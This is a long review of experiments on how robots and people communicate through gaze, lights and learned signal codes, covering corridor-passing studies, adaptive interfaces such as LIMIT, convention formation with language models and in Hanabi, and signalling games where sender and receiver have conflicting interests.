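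The researchers interpret both experiments as evidence that people weigh gaze by its usefulness. The second experiment fits this interpretation less well. The letter was equally likely to appear under either bottle, so the gaze did not help people find it, but their attention still followed the gaze when the gaze made sense in the situation. Perhaps a quick shift of attention depends on habit and plausibility, while a deliberate choice depends more on how often the cue has been right. If so, an unreliable robot head could keep distracting people after they had stopped relying on its gaze.

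### Cues that people already understand

*Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people use a robot's gaze without being told to look for it. The researchers first watched pairs of people play a game in which one player secretly chose one of 14 objects on a table and the other asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. Players often glanced at their chosen object just before answering. They tried to conceal this cue, but the researchers turned it into a signal by programming two robots to make the same glance. In half the rounds, the robot looked at its object twice, for 400 milliseconds each time.

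The 26 participants needed fewer questions and less time in the rounds with glances. In a separate test, 12 people tried to identify which object a robot or a person was glancing at. They were right 32% of the time with Robovie (a robot with simplified features), 40% with Geminoid (a highly lifelike android) and 38% with a human. Chance was 7%. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other objects, 40% accuracy would give the guesser about 0.6 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from a yes-or-no question. Glances can therefore save people time even when they misread most of them.

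The time saving was statistically significant with Geminoid but not with Robovie, which Mutlu and colleagues take as a sign that lifelike faces convey intentions better. The evidence for this is weak. The Geminoid result was borderline, and finding a significant saving with only one robot does not establish that the savings differ between the two. People also read the two robots' gaze about equally well.

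The lamp in the Texas corridor experiments worked like a car's turn signal, which people were expected to know already. In a pilot with 13 people, some took the flashing side as the way the robot would go (the indicator code in the corridor game), while others took it as the way they should go themselves (the arrow code). Fernandez, John and colleagues then ran the turn-signal experiment described earlier, with four groups of ten people (*Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, 2018). When the robot used its lamp, a demonstration cut conflicts from 90% of runs to 20%. Without the lamp, it cut them only from 100% to 70%.

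The three runs without conflict after a demonstration with no lamp could be due to chance, or people may have been more careful around a robot they had already seen swerve once. Fernandez and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot's curvier path complicates the comparison. But the lamp made a much larger difference after a demonstration than before one, so most of the benefit probably came from learning what the lamp meant.

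Because a demonstration needs space and the robot has to recognise who is new, Hart and colleagues tested their animated head against the lamp without a demonstration. All 11 people who met the robot with the lamp came into conflict with it, compared with 8 of the 16 who met the robot with the head. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred (Fisher's exact test). The team had excluded 11 of the original 38 participants, eight of them because a software fault affected their runs.

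Both groups had very little time to read the signal before the robot turned. If a person walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.75, the distance between them shrinks from 4 metres, where the robot signalled, to 2.75 metres, where it began to turn, in about 0.6 seconds. In that time the lamp could flash roughly once, and the head, which took 1.5 seconds to turn, was less than halfway round. In the 2018 experiment people had about two seconds to see the lamp, but without a demonstration it still hardly helped, so more time alone would probably not have made the lamp's meaning clear.

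Spot's viewers read its lights somewhat better than its body movements, which suggests that cues borrowed from human behaviour are not the only ones that carry meaning. However, the viewers had been introduced to the signals, and a bow from a four-legged robot is less familiar than a turn of the head.

Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022), in *Humans Can't Resist Robot Eyes*, also found that a cue need not look human to work. In their online experiment, 184 people saw photographed human eyes, stylised robot eyes or arrows as cues to where a letter would appear. The cues were right 80% of the time, and people responded about 200 milliseconds faster when they were. The benefit was largest for one of the robot eye designs, smaller for arrows and smallest for the human eyes. The human eyes were smaller and had less contrast, which may explain the smaller benefit. Because all the cues were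 usually right, people had a reason to follow them deliberately, so the experiment cannot show that people follow robot eyes by reflex. It does show that people can use an artificial symbol quickly when they already know what it means.

The turn signal had a different problem, since people could already read it in two ways. They know it from cars, but in a corridor they do not necessarily think of the robot as a car. A head turn has fewer plausible readings there. Engineers should therefore ask how many ways people could read a cue where the robot will use it, as well as whether they have seen it before.

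A cue must also stand out from what the robot is doing anyway. In *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021), 84 people sorted blocks at a table with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Before moving an arm, the robot gave one of six signals or none. People correctly marked where the signal had come from 86% of the time for a lit bracelet near the gripper, but only 22% of the time for a twitch of the elbow, which they easily confused with other arm movements. On average, though, lights and movements were equally noticeable, and people's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the two.

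### Guessing and coordinating

Most of these experiments measure how well people guess what a robot's cues mean. *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016), for example, found that lights helped people identify what a distant robot was doing. In a signalling game, however, a correct guess is useful only if it leads the person to take the right action in time.

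| Experiment | What people did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Chose the robot's next action after a clip | Guessing |
| Lúčny and colleagues | Touched the place where an arm was heading | Guessing |
| Mutlu and colleagues | Identified the robot's secret choice | Guessing, with time and questions counted |
| Perez-Osorio and colleagues, sorting task | Placed cubes for points after the robot's hint | Use of advice in a decision |
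| LeMasurier and colleagues, signal ratings | Worked beside a robot, then rated its signals | Noticing and self-reported understanding |
| Fernandez and colleagues; Hart and colleagues | Walked past a robot in a corridor | Coordination |

The sorting task with iCub has the same structure as Lewis's game. But the robot gave advice about the bars rather than about its own next move, and the person's choice didn't affect what it did afterwards. In the corridor, by contrast, both the person and the robot fail if the person takes the robot's lane.

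Viewers of Spot's lights in a video survey were right 58% of the time, while an unexplained lamp in a Texas corridor prevented only one conflict in ten. The viewers knew there was a signal to interpret, chose from a list of answers and faced no consequences for a wrong one. The people in the corridor were walking to the other end and had a couple of seconds to notice the lamp, interpret it and give up their habit of keeping right. Accuracy in a video survey is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of how often a signal will help.

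Visual cues also improve coordination when people work beside a robot. In Sonawani, Zhou and Ben Amor (2023), *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues*, 22 people each sorted 12 cubes while a robot arm sorted six others from the same table. A projector marked the arm's next cube, showed a moving preview of the arm one second ahead, did both, or did neither. On average, people finished 7.1 seconds after the robot without projections and 1.2 seconds after it with both. They also found the task less mentally demanding with both. The mark alone helped, though only just significantly, while the preview alone had no significant effect on finishing times. Dragan's thesis reports that predictable and legible motion also improved performance in a physical task people shared with a robot, and made them more comfortable with it.

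When two people pass in a corridor, each watches the other and adjusts. Even the corridor experiments test only half of this, because the robot always moved to its left, whatever the person did, and stopped if they came within a metre of each other. A robot that noticed the person had already moved into the lane on its left could have gone right instead, and might not have needed a signal.

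## Studies of machines and people adapting to each other

The corridor robot in Texas signalled in the same way whatever the person did. The software in *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) instead starts with no set meanings for its signals and develops them with each user.

Their main example is a person searching a room for a lost phone. The software has the phone's location and controls two strips of lights, while the person sees only the lights. One person might read the left strip as how far across the room to go, and another as how far forward. The engineers do not set the meaning in advance or tell the software what the person is trying to do. The software has only the phone's location, the signals it has shown, and the person's positions and movements.

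LIMIT assumes that if people understand a signal, their movements will depend on the hidden information. The measure of this dependence is

information gain = *H*(action) − *H*(action | hidden information),

where *H* is uncertainty in bits, for a person at a given position. The gain is large when a person's movements vary from search to search, but anyone who had the phone's location could predict them.

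Computing this exactly is impractical when positions and brightness vary continuously. LIMIT therefore trains three neural networks towards a similar result. A signal policy chooses what to show, a human model predicts how the person will move in response, and a decoder works backwards from movements to the phone's location. They improve in a loop:

1. The signal policy picks a signal, given the phone's location and the person's position.
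2. The person moves, and the software stores the location, position, signal and movement.
3. The software draws a batch of stored records, favouring recent ones. It compares each recorded movement with the one that the human model now predicts. The difference is the "convey" error.
4. The software simulates a short walk with the human model, and the decoder estimates the phone's location from that walk. The difference from the true location is the "distinguish" error.
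5. The software adjusts all three networks to reduce the sum of the two errors, and the loop begins again.

Without the convey error, the human model could end up describing an imaginary person who responds perfectly to arbitrary signals. Only the distinguish error pushes the signals for different locations apart. In simulations, LIMIT usually did better than a version with only the convey error, but often not significantly better than a version with only the distinguish error.

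Information gain can be high even when the person does not find the phone. In the corridor game with two equally likely directions, the gain reaches its maximum of 1 bit whether the person always reads the lamp correctly or always reads it the wrong way round. Accuracies of 90% and 10% both give 0.53 bits. Christie and Losey acknowledge this problem with an example in which a blue light means right and a red light means left, but the person reads them the other way round. The reversal does not lower the information gain, so nothing prompts the software to change its code, and the person has to notice the failures and change their reading.

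This division of labour may help because only the person reacts to failure, whereas two players who both change after every failure can keep swapping codes indefinitely. LIMIT also avoids a problem with rewarding software whenever a person steps aside, which is that the software can earn its reward by producing that response every time. Under LIMIT, a response that never varies gives no information gain.

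LIMIT assumes that people should act differently whenever the hidden information differs. Christie and Losey point out that this is often false on the road. For example, a driver going straight ahead should not react to a pedestrian on the opposite pavement, but LIMIT might learn signals that make the driver slow down.

### Tests with people

Christie and Losey first tested a code that LIMIT had learned from simulated people. In an online experiment, 37 participants saw two coloured bars, clicked where they thought a phone was hidden, and then saw its true location. Over nine rounds with each code, their clicks landed closer to the phone with LIMIT's code than with a randomly generated one. LIMIT's code stayed fixed, so the experiment tested whether people could learn it but not whether the software could adapt to them.

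In a second study, the person and the machine both adapted. Eleven people carried two LED strips around an empty space about three metres square, looking for an invisible target. They made ten searches with LIMIT and ten with a rival method that also received a score for how well the person had done. People ended closer to the target with LIMIT, but did not walk significantly less or finish significantly sooner. In two other tasks, people guided a robot arm using musical notes or the pressure of inflatable bags. With LIMIT, they were not significantly more accurate, but they moved the arm less and finished sooner. The statistical tests treated repeated attempts by the same 11 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

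Neither study compared LIMIT with a sensible code designed by an engineer, so neither establishes that adapting beats a good fixed code. People can improve with fixed signals too. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, people aged 65 to 85 became more accurate at reading a robot cat's icons, sounds and light patterns, which its designers had chosen beforehand. Icons worked better than sounds, and people particularly needed icons when the robot did something unexpected.

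LIMIT also needs repeated meetings. In a simulation, its signals settled within ten interactions with a new simulated person. The method might suit a robot that works with the same person every day, but most people who pass a delivery robot will not meet it ten times.

In *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024) tried to speed up this process by building in expectations that most people share. Suppose a light on a car's roof shows how aggressively the car drives. LIMIT might settle on full brightness for aggressive driving, half brightness for defensive driving and darkness for anything in between. People could learn this, but they would probably expect full brightness and darkness to have opposite meanings.

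The new method adds a third error to the other two:

(signal for *z* + signal for −*z*)².

Here *z* is the message, from −1 for fully defensive to 1 for fully aggressive, and the signal runs from −1 for dark to 1 for fully lit. The error is zero when opposite messages have opposite signals. If the light shows 0.8 for fully aggressive driving, it should show −0.8 for fully defensive driving and 0 for a balance of the two. Either end of the signal scale can mean "aggressive", so the software can adapt to the person. This rule would not help with the two lamps in the corridor, because the indicator code and the arrow code both satisfy it.

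Christie and colleagues also tried a rule that ties the size of a change in the signal to the size of the change in the message. It did worse in simulations, and the two rules interfered with each other because one spread the signals out and the other drew them together.

Fifteen people then used LIMIT, the new method and the earlier rival in two tasks. They looked for hidden treasure, and they tried to pass an automated car that might stay in its lane, move into theirs or move out of their way. With the new method, people got closest to the treasure and had fewer collisions, though the difference in collisions was borderline.

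### A robot that demonstrates its own code

A year before LIMIT, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied the reverse problem, in which a person has to learn how a robot interprets signals. The person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the software infers which object they want, so that it can finish the movement. If a notepad lies next to a marker, pushing the joystick straight towards the notepad leaves it unclear which of the two the person wants. A newcomer has no way of knowing that it helps to exaggerate by aiming to the side of the notepad farther from the marker. This makes the choice clear sooner, just as a small detour can make a robot's own goal easier to guess.

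The robot therefore shows the person which joystick push would be most informative. Its software picks the object the person most probably wants and calculates which push would most increase its confidence that this is the right object. It then steers the arm in that direction, within a limit on how inefficient the detour may be. The person sees the arm swing wide on its way to the notepad and can copy the movement with the joystick next time.

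Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this can save effort. If people have to find the code by trial and error, the expected number of wrong pushes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, but it stops growing if the robot demonstrates the code and people copy it.

They tested the method with 27 people in three groups. One group got no help with the code, another got written instructions, and for the third the robot demonstrated its code through the arm's motion. Success meant completing the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant. When the two objects were far apart, demonstrations worked better than no help, but not significantly better than instructions. In two arrangements with the objects closer together, demonstrations worked better than either.

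The advantage over instructions also appeared with a deliberately strange code, in which small side-to-side movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "reach for the soup can". Demonstrations also worked well in the Texas turn-signal experiment.

People did not transfer what they had learned to a new arrangement of objects, where their signals became only 2% to 4% clearer in every group. The robot gave no assistance in that test, so people may have seen no reason to exaggerate. Eight of the nine people in the demonstration group learned the code within one or two attempts. The ninth never learned it and kept pushing the joystick against the robot's guidance. The proof assumes that people copy the robot, so it does not apply to someone who resists.

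### Conventions between people and language models

Two people in conversation learn each other's signals and adjust their own at the same time. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) found that robotics research often treats learning from people and signalling to them as separate problems. Recent experiments with language models combine the two, but the signals are words rather than visual cues.

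*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game played with tangrams, ambiguous figures made from simple shapes. One player described a figure, and the other picked it out of ten. Both then saw whether the choice was right and swapped roles for the next round. Each pair played 50 rounds, so every figure came up five times. The players were 109 students and OpenAI's GPT-5, and nobody told the students whether their partner was human.

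| Pair | Accuracy in first and last ten rounds | Words per description, first and last ten rounds | Overlap between successive descriptions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, 93% | 20, 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, 99% | 58, 56 | About twice as high |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.30 |

The overlap is the number of words shared by two successive descriptions of the same figure, divided by the number of different words across both. Two people quickly agreed on short names such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 settled on long geometric descriptions, which they repeated almost exactly. Mixed pairs improved a little but still ended less accurate than two people had been at the start.

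One obvious obstacle was that people and GPT-5 described the figures in different styles. People mostly used analogies (68% of descriptions in human pairs), while GPT-5 rarely used them with another copy of itself (5%). People in mixed pairs often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, its next description was also no more similar to the last one after a success than after a failure. In every other combination of players, success made people and GPT-5 more likely to reuse their words.

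Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as those in human pairs, but mixed pairs became only slightly more accurate and remained well behind human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together, so message length was not the main problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure before they can build on each other's descriptions, in which case the ability to form conventions would depend on how the two partners are matched.

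Two copies of a model do not always succeed either. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched photographs of 12 similar baskets over four rounds. The partners could chat freely, but the same partner described the baskets in every round. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points per round in human pairs and fell by 5 when both partners were copies of GPT-5.2. It fell by 15 points per round when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly, and the task differed from the tangram game in several other ways. It is therefore unclear why the two studies disagree about pairs of models. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.2 is a current model, and newer ones may adapt to people better.

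Models can be trained to adapt their descriptions to a listener. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a model generate several descriptions of a picture, tested them on a simulated listener, and trained the model to prefer the shortest one that worked. With human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, and listeners' success rose by about 15%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52% faster than to a model that had not learned to adapt.

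The model had to be trained for both success and brevity. Training for success alone led to longer descriptions as the game went on, while training for brevity alone produced short ones that people misunderstood. The trained model always described and the person always chose, so the setup was closer to a robot signalling with lamps than to a conversation, and it did not test whether the model could also adopt a person's conventions.

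### What people read into a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. If someone plays a card that does not fit any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in the partner's hand. Experienced players use hints to convey more than their literal content. If someone points out a single red card, for example, they may mean "play this now".

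Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this extra meaning. For each card played, they calculated the probability of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5, and the stacks need a red 2 or a blue 4. If eight cards the player cannot see match the hints, and three of those would fit, the literal probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

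| Who played the card | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points | Gap on risky plays only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a human partner | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 | 45.2 |
| A person with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| A rule-based agent with another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | −3.5 |

A play is risky if it could fail according to the literal information. The rule-based agents made few risky plays, since 82% of the cards they played were certain to fit, so their small gap is partly due to caution.

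A gap can also arise when a partner simply tends to point out playable cards and the player follows a fixed rule such as "play what the hint touches". The cards people passed over are better evidence that they interpreted hints. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card people in human pairs chose.

The benefit depended on the partner. The games with AI partners used three agents. One gave informative hints without reasoning about what the person would do next, and people playing with it failed 34% of the time. The other two chose each hint for the action it should prompt, and people playing with them failed 18% and 14% of the time. The cards people chose to play were about equally risky in the literal sense with all three agents.

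People's habits could also work against them. Human pairs sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed out, and failed in 22% of these cases, while the literal content of the hints predicted 69%. People with AI partners failed in 84% of such cases, against a prediction of 72%. They may have read a nonexistent message into their partner's choices, like a person in the corridor who reads an indicator as an arrow. However, the two groups played on different platforms, and many of the human pairs probably belonged to an online community that teaches its own conventions.

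Artificial agents have a similar problem with unfamiliar partners. Many learn by playing with copies of themselves. According to Fukushima and colleagues' summary of earlier work, such agents can score highly using conventions that then fail with separately trained agents. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained this way did badly with people. Other-Play, a training method designed to discourage arbitrary conventions, produced agents that scored higher with people.

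Another method, off-belief learning, controls how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. At level 1, the agent learns to treat past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it infers little from a hint beyond its literal content. At each higher level, it interprets actions as if an agent from the level below had chosen them. The convention gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, so a large gap is not unique to people.

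Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used this series of agents to find out which conventions people and machines share. One rule, playing a card that the partner has just pointed out by its colour, accounted for three quarters of the gap at level 5. In situations that people and agents both met often, their gaps were similar. Both gaps were largest in the middle of the game, although people's conventions started to help earlier and remained useful for longer.

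The main difference was what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. In 193 plays, people responded to a colour hint by immediately playing a card that no hint had touched. Based only on the literal content of the hints, these plays had a 70% chance of failing, but only 6% failed. The level 5 agents hardly ever tried this. The players' community teaches the move, so the figures do not show how often casual players would discover it. A larger gap between the literal and actual failure rates also does not mean better play, as the level 5 agents scored 24 out of 25 on average and the people 18.5.

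### What carries over to visual cues

These games use typed words and card hints, and every message arrives intact. Players do not have to notice a lamp while walking or respond before a robot turns. The games' accuracy figures therefore do not measure how well people would read a robot's lights or gaze, and they do not show that a robot and a person would fail to agree on a visual code. The way people draw meaning from a partner's choice of signal may still carry over to robots' visual cues.

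Indirect reference has a visual counterpart. In the game with bananas and scorpions, senders put a token on the box with the scorpion to tell receivers to open the other two boxes. Software trained to associate each token only with the box it touches would miss this meaning.

The tangram results also suggest a risk that software might choose light patterns that another copy of itself can easily tell apart but that a person would group differently. An engineer who tested robots only with other robots would miss this, since two copies of GPT-5 reached 99% accuracy with descriptions that suited them. People's tendency to shorten their signals, however, does not seem to depend on pictures. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that human pairs also became briefer and more successful when they had to identify words.

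In their last experiment, Fukushima and Puphal took eight of the situations that contributed most to the level 5 agents' gap and stopped the agents from playing cards in them. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lost the agents 1.84. In another test, the researchers stopped agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint, and many of those plays happened a turn later. Similarly, if people can see both a robot's lamp and its head, switching off either cue might make little difference. An engineer who tested each cue on its own could then conclude that neither matters.

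### Success without shared meaning

Two machines can coordinate perfectly while using the same signals in opposite ways. Suppose two delivery robots take turns to signal and give way, and have learned the following codes:

| | When signalling, lights the lamp on | When giving way, treats a lit lamp as marking |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | the side it will take | the side left free |
| Robot B | the side it will leave free | the side the other robot will take |

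When A signals, it uses the indicator code, and B reads the signal as an indicator. When B signals, it uses the arrow code, and A reads the signal as an arrow. Every meeting between them succeeds, but each robot would misread its own signals, so two copies of A would block each other every time.

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found that simulated agents often end up in this position. In their version of Lewis's game, the sender sees a red or green state and sends a signal, and the receiver then opens or closes a switch. The sender never sees the switch and the receiver never sees the state, and neither knows in advance which action goes with which state. They share only the signal and a reward of 1 or −1. Each agent plays both roles over 10,000 rounds and repeats what has worked.

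After 10,000 rounds, pairs received the full reward in essentially all of the 1,000 runs. In about 40% of the runs, the receiver nearly always responded to a signal as the sender would have, and in another 40% it almost never did. Both outcomes earned the same reward, so the agents had no incentive to change.

When a third agent joined, pairs with a shared reading adapted to the newcomer, while pairs with opposite readings generally did not. Over all runs, the average reward settled at 0.80, which corresponds to success in 90% of rounds. In the corridor, a third robot would have to read A's lamps as indicators and B's as arrows. If it used one reading for both, it would fail every time with one of them.

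Three agents that all played with one another from the start avoided the problem almost entirely. The corridor example shows why. A third robot with a single way of reading lamps can understand both A and B only if they signal with the same code. By the same argument, all three must signal alike, and each must read lamps the way it uses them. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of the three agents apart during learning, opposite readings returned, and the average reward fell to 0.71 once those two could meet. Having four agents did not help if they were split into two groups that had never played with each other.

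No people took part in these simulations. Kondylidis and colleagues use agents that share almost no observations as an extreme model of humans and machines that perceive the world differently. A person in a corridor usually knows which sidestep avoids a robot going left, and could notice that they mean one thing when they use a signal and understand another when they see it. The risk of this mismatch is probably greatest when a person and a robot use the same gesture. For example, a person might wave a robot through but read the robot's wave as a request to stop.

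Opposite readings of the signals can also mislead a machine about its partner's goal. Suppose a sender assumes that the receiver acts on each signal as the sender would. If they read the signals in opposite ways, the sender will conclude that the action that fails in each state is the rewarded one. It could keep succeeding with its usual partner despite this mistake.

A high success rate with a familiar partner is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning. Swapping roles is a stricter test, as in the tangram game, where each player had to both give and follow descriptions. Introducing a new partner is another, and it is especially important for software like LIMIT, which can learn a different code with each person. The argument about three agents no longer applies when a robot changes its code for each partner. Two colleagues could each work well with the same robot and still disagree about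 what its lights mean when it signals to both at once.

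## Experiments in which sender and receiver have different interests

In the corridor experiments, the people and the robot's operators wanted the same thing. When the sender can gain by misleading the receiver, models predict that the receiver may still get some information, though less than they would like. Researchers have tested this with pairs of people, competing robots, and people playing for points or money against a robot or an animated face.

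### People who could mislead each other

The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers and listeners normally cooperate to make communication work. *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2015) studied what happens when their interests differ and signals cost too little to rule out bluffing. Theory predicts that the signals will then be partly informative.

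Suppose one robot in three needs the whole corridor, but every robot gains 1 point if the person stands aside. The person scores 1 for standing aside for a robot that needs the room or walking past one that does not, and 0 otherwise. A robot loses 0.1 points by signalling if it needs the room and 0.4 if it does not. The 0.4-point loss is too small to keep signals honest, because a bluff could gain the robot 1 point. In the partly informative equilibrium, every robot that needs the room signals, and so do half of the others, so a robot that signals has a 50% chance of needing the room. People stand aside for 40% of signals, so a bluffing robot gains 0.4 points on average, which only offsets what it loses by signalling.

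The signal is informative, because a robot that doesn't signal never needs the room. But the person's average score is two thirds, the same as if they never stood aside. Only the robots that need the room benefit, so partial communication does not necessarily help the receiver.

Rubin and colleagues found that people learned to communicate without fully shared interests. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), concludes more cautiously that partial communication can occur.

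The signal can also be a movement. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* (2015), Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun had two people jointly control a movement across a plane, each in one direction. The sender knew where the receiver's target was, but could reveal it only by moving in a way that was costly to the sender. The researchers saw both signalling and pooling. As their model predicted, people signalled less when signalling was more costly and when the receiver was less uncertain to begin with. By the same logic, an operator who loses time when a robot takes a legible detour has less reason to use one where people can already guess the robot's route.

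People often tell each other more than theory predicts. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, call this a persistent finding and compare two explanations, a preference for honesty and differences in how people reason about their opponents. In their experiment, most truthful messages were also the best response to what the senders believed about their opponents.

An earlier experiment gives more support to the first explanation. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, spend money to be believed, or do both. Senders preferred free messages. As the two sides' interests moved further apart, communication through free messages tended to break down, and some senders began to pay. The model that fitted best assumes that lying makes the liar worse off. If people are so informative partly because they dislike lying, the result may not carry over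 to robots, which have no such dislike unless engineers build in an equivalent.

### Robots that compete for food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated robots that competed for food over 500 generations. Ten robots at a time drove around an arena three metres square, which held a food source and a poison source. Both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Each generation had 1,000 robots, and the best-scoring fifth supplied the genes for the next, with some mutation. The researchers repeated the process 20 times.

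Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that led others to the food was likely to be worse off. But even lights that came on at random revealed where the food was, because robots that had found it stayed there and their blue light became concentrated around it. In a version where the lights always came on at random, the robots evolved to move towards blue, so the light served as a cue rather than a signal.

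When the use of the light could evolve too, the information it carried peaked in generation 16 and then fell. The peak was low, at 0.12 on a scale from 0, where the light gives no clue to the direction of the food, to 1, where it always reveals the direction. Robots evolved to keep their lights off, especially near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near it. Even so, the light remained slightly informative, and robots still tended to move towards it.

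Mitri and colleagues explain this by a weakening incentive to hide. As the blue light became less informative, robots evolved to respond to it less. A robot near the food then attracted fewer rivals and lost less by lighting up, so selection against lighting up there weakened until it was only strong enough to offset new mutations. About 11% of the robots were still lit for more than half of their time near the food. The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

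A further test points to a second reason why the light stayed informative. When the researchers made mutations 100 times rarer from generation 250 onwards, robots lit up near the food a third less often, but the light was about as informative as before. With fewer mutations the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food. This made up for each robot lighting up less, since eight robots that are each lit an eighth of the time give off as much light as one that is always lit. As long as the robots lit up at all, their positions kept the light informative.

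In earlier experiments by Floreano's group, colonies of genetically similar robots evolved cooperative signals, while some robots in mixed colonies evolved deceptive ones. This fits the role of common interest in the models. The later experiment suggests that competitors may leave a cue in place once it is too weak for others to rely on. A robot's operator would likewise gain little by hiding a cue that passers-by ignore, and could not easily hide the robot's movement.

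### A robot whose gestures reduced trust

People also give away information about how they will treat a stranger. Researchers from Northeastern University, MIT and Cornell asked 43 pairs of students who had never met to talk for five minutes, either face to face or by text chat. Each pair then played one round of a money game. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. If both players gave away all their tokens, they earned $8 each. If one kept everything and the other gave everything, the first earned $12 and the second earned nothing.

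Students who had talked face to face predicted how many tokens their partner would give with about 37% less error than students who had used text chat, although the difference was only just significant. The researchers then searched recordings of 12 kinds of gesture for a combination linked to keeping tokens, and settled on touching one's hands, touching one's face, crossing one's arms and leaning back. None of the four was a significant predictor alone, and because the researchers found the combination by searching, the link could be partly due to chance.

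To check this, they used Nexi, a humanoid robot with hidden operators who controlled its speech and gestures. Sixty-four people talked with it for ten minutes and then played the same game. Nexi made the four gestures with 31 of them and ordinary conversational gestures with the rest. People who saw the four gestures rated Nexi as less trustworthy, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but liked it no less. Those who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer.

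The effect on money was small. The coefficients in the published analysis imply that the loss of trust reduced what Nexi received by about 0.18 of a token, out of a possible four. The experimenters varied only the gestures, so the link between trust and tokens is a correlation.

Among the students, the gestures were related to how a player would treat a partner. Nexi's gestures depended only on which group a participant was in, so they did not indicate how many tokens the robot would give. People still took them as a bad sign. They may have believed that the robot had intentions, or they may have used the gestures to predict its behaviour without thinking about whether it had a mind. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Are social robots inherently deceptive?* (Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) calls for careful scrutiny of experimental results in this field and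 collaboration with philosophers of mind.

Features that never change are even less connected to a robot's next decision. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot* (2025) describes a game in which people risk money with Furhat, a robot head, while it shows eight faces that differ in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow width. If people risk more money with one face than another, they are relying on features unrelated to what the software will do.

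### Faces in bargaining and cooperation games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, had 26 students propose a division of 1,000 yen (about $10) to a small robot whose head was a screen showing a face made of a few lines. For half of the students, the corners of the mouth rose or fell as the student moved a slider to try out different offers, while for the other half the mouth stayed straight. In a second experiment, 40 students saw the same drawing on a computer and were told that it showed the reactions of someone they knew in another room.

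| Supposed partner | Average offer with a moving mouth | Average offer with a still mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 51.6% | 38.7% |
| Acquaintance | 51.1% | 40.2% |

The extra generosity would probably have cost the students money in an ordinary ultimatum game. Raising an offer from 38.7% to 51.6% pays only if the partner would have refused the lower offer more than about 21% of the time. Terada and Takeuchi cite a review of earlier experiments in which the average offer was 40% and people refused 16% of offers.

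Ten of the 13 students who saw the robot's mouth move said after the game that they had realised a simple program was controlling it. Terada and Takeuchi infer that expressions can influence people who know they are automatic. However, some of the students may not have thought about the program while deciding what to offer. The mouth was also exactly straight at an offer of 50%, so it may have served as a marker for an even split. Offers to the robot with the moving mouth varied much less than offers to the other robot, which fits this explanation. Terada and Takeuchi suggest testing it by making the mouth straight at a different offer.

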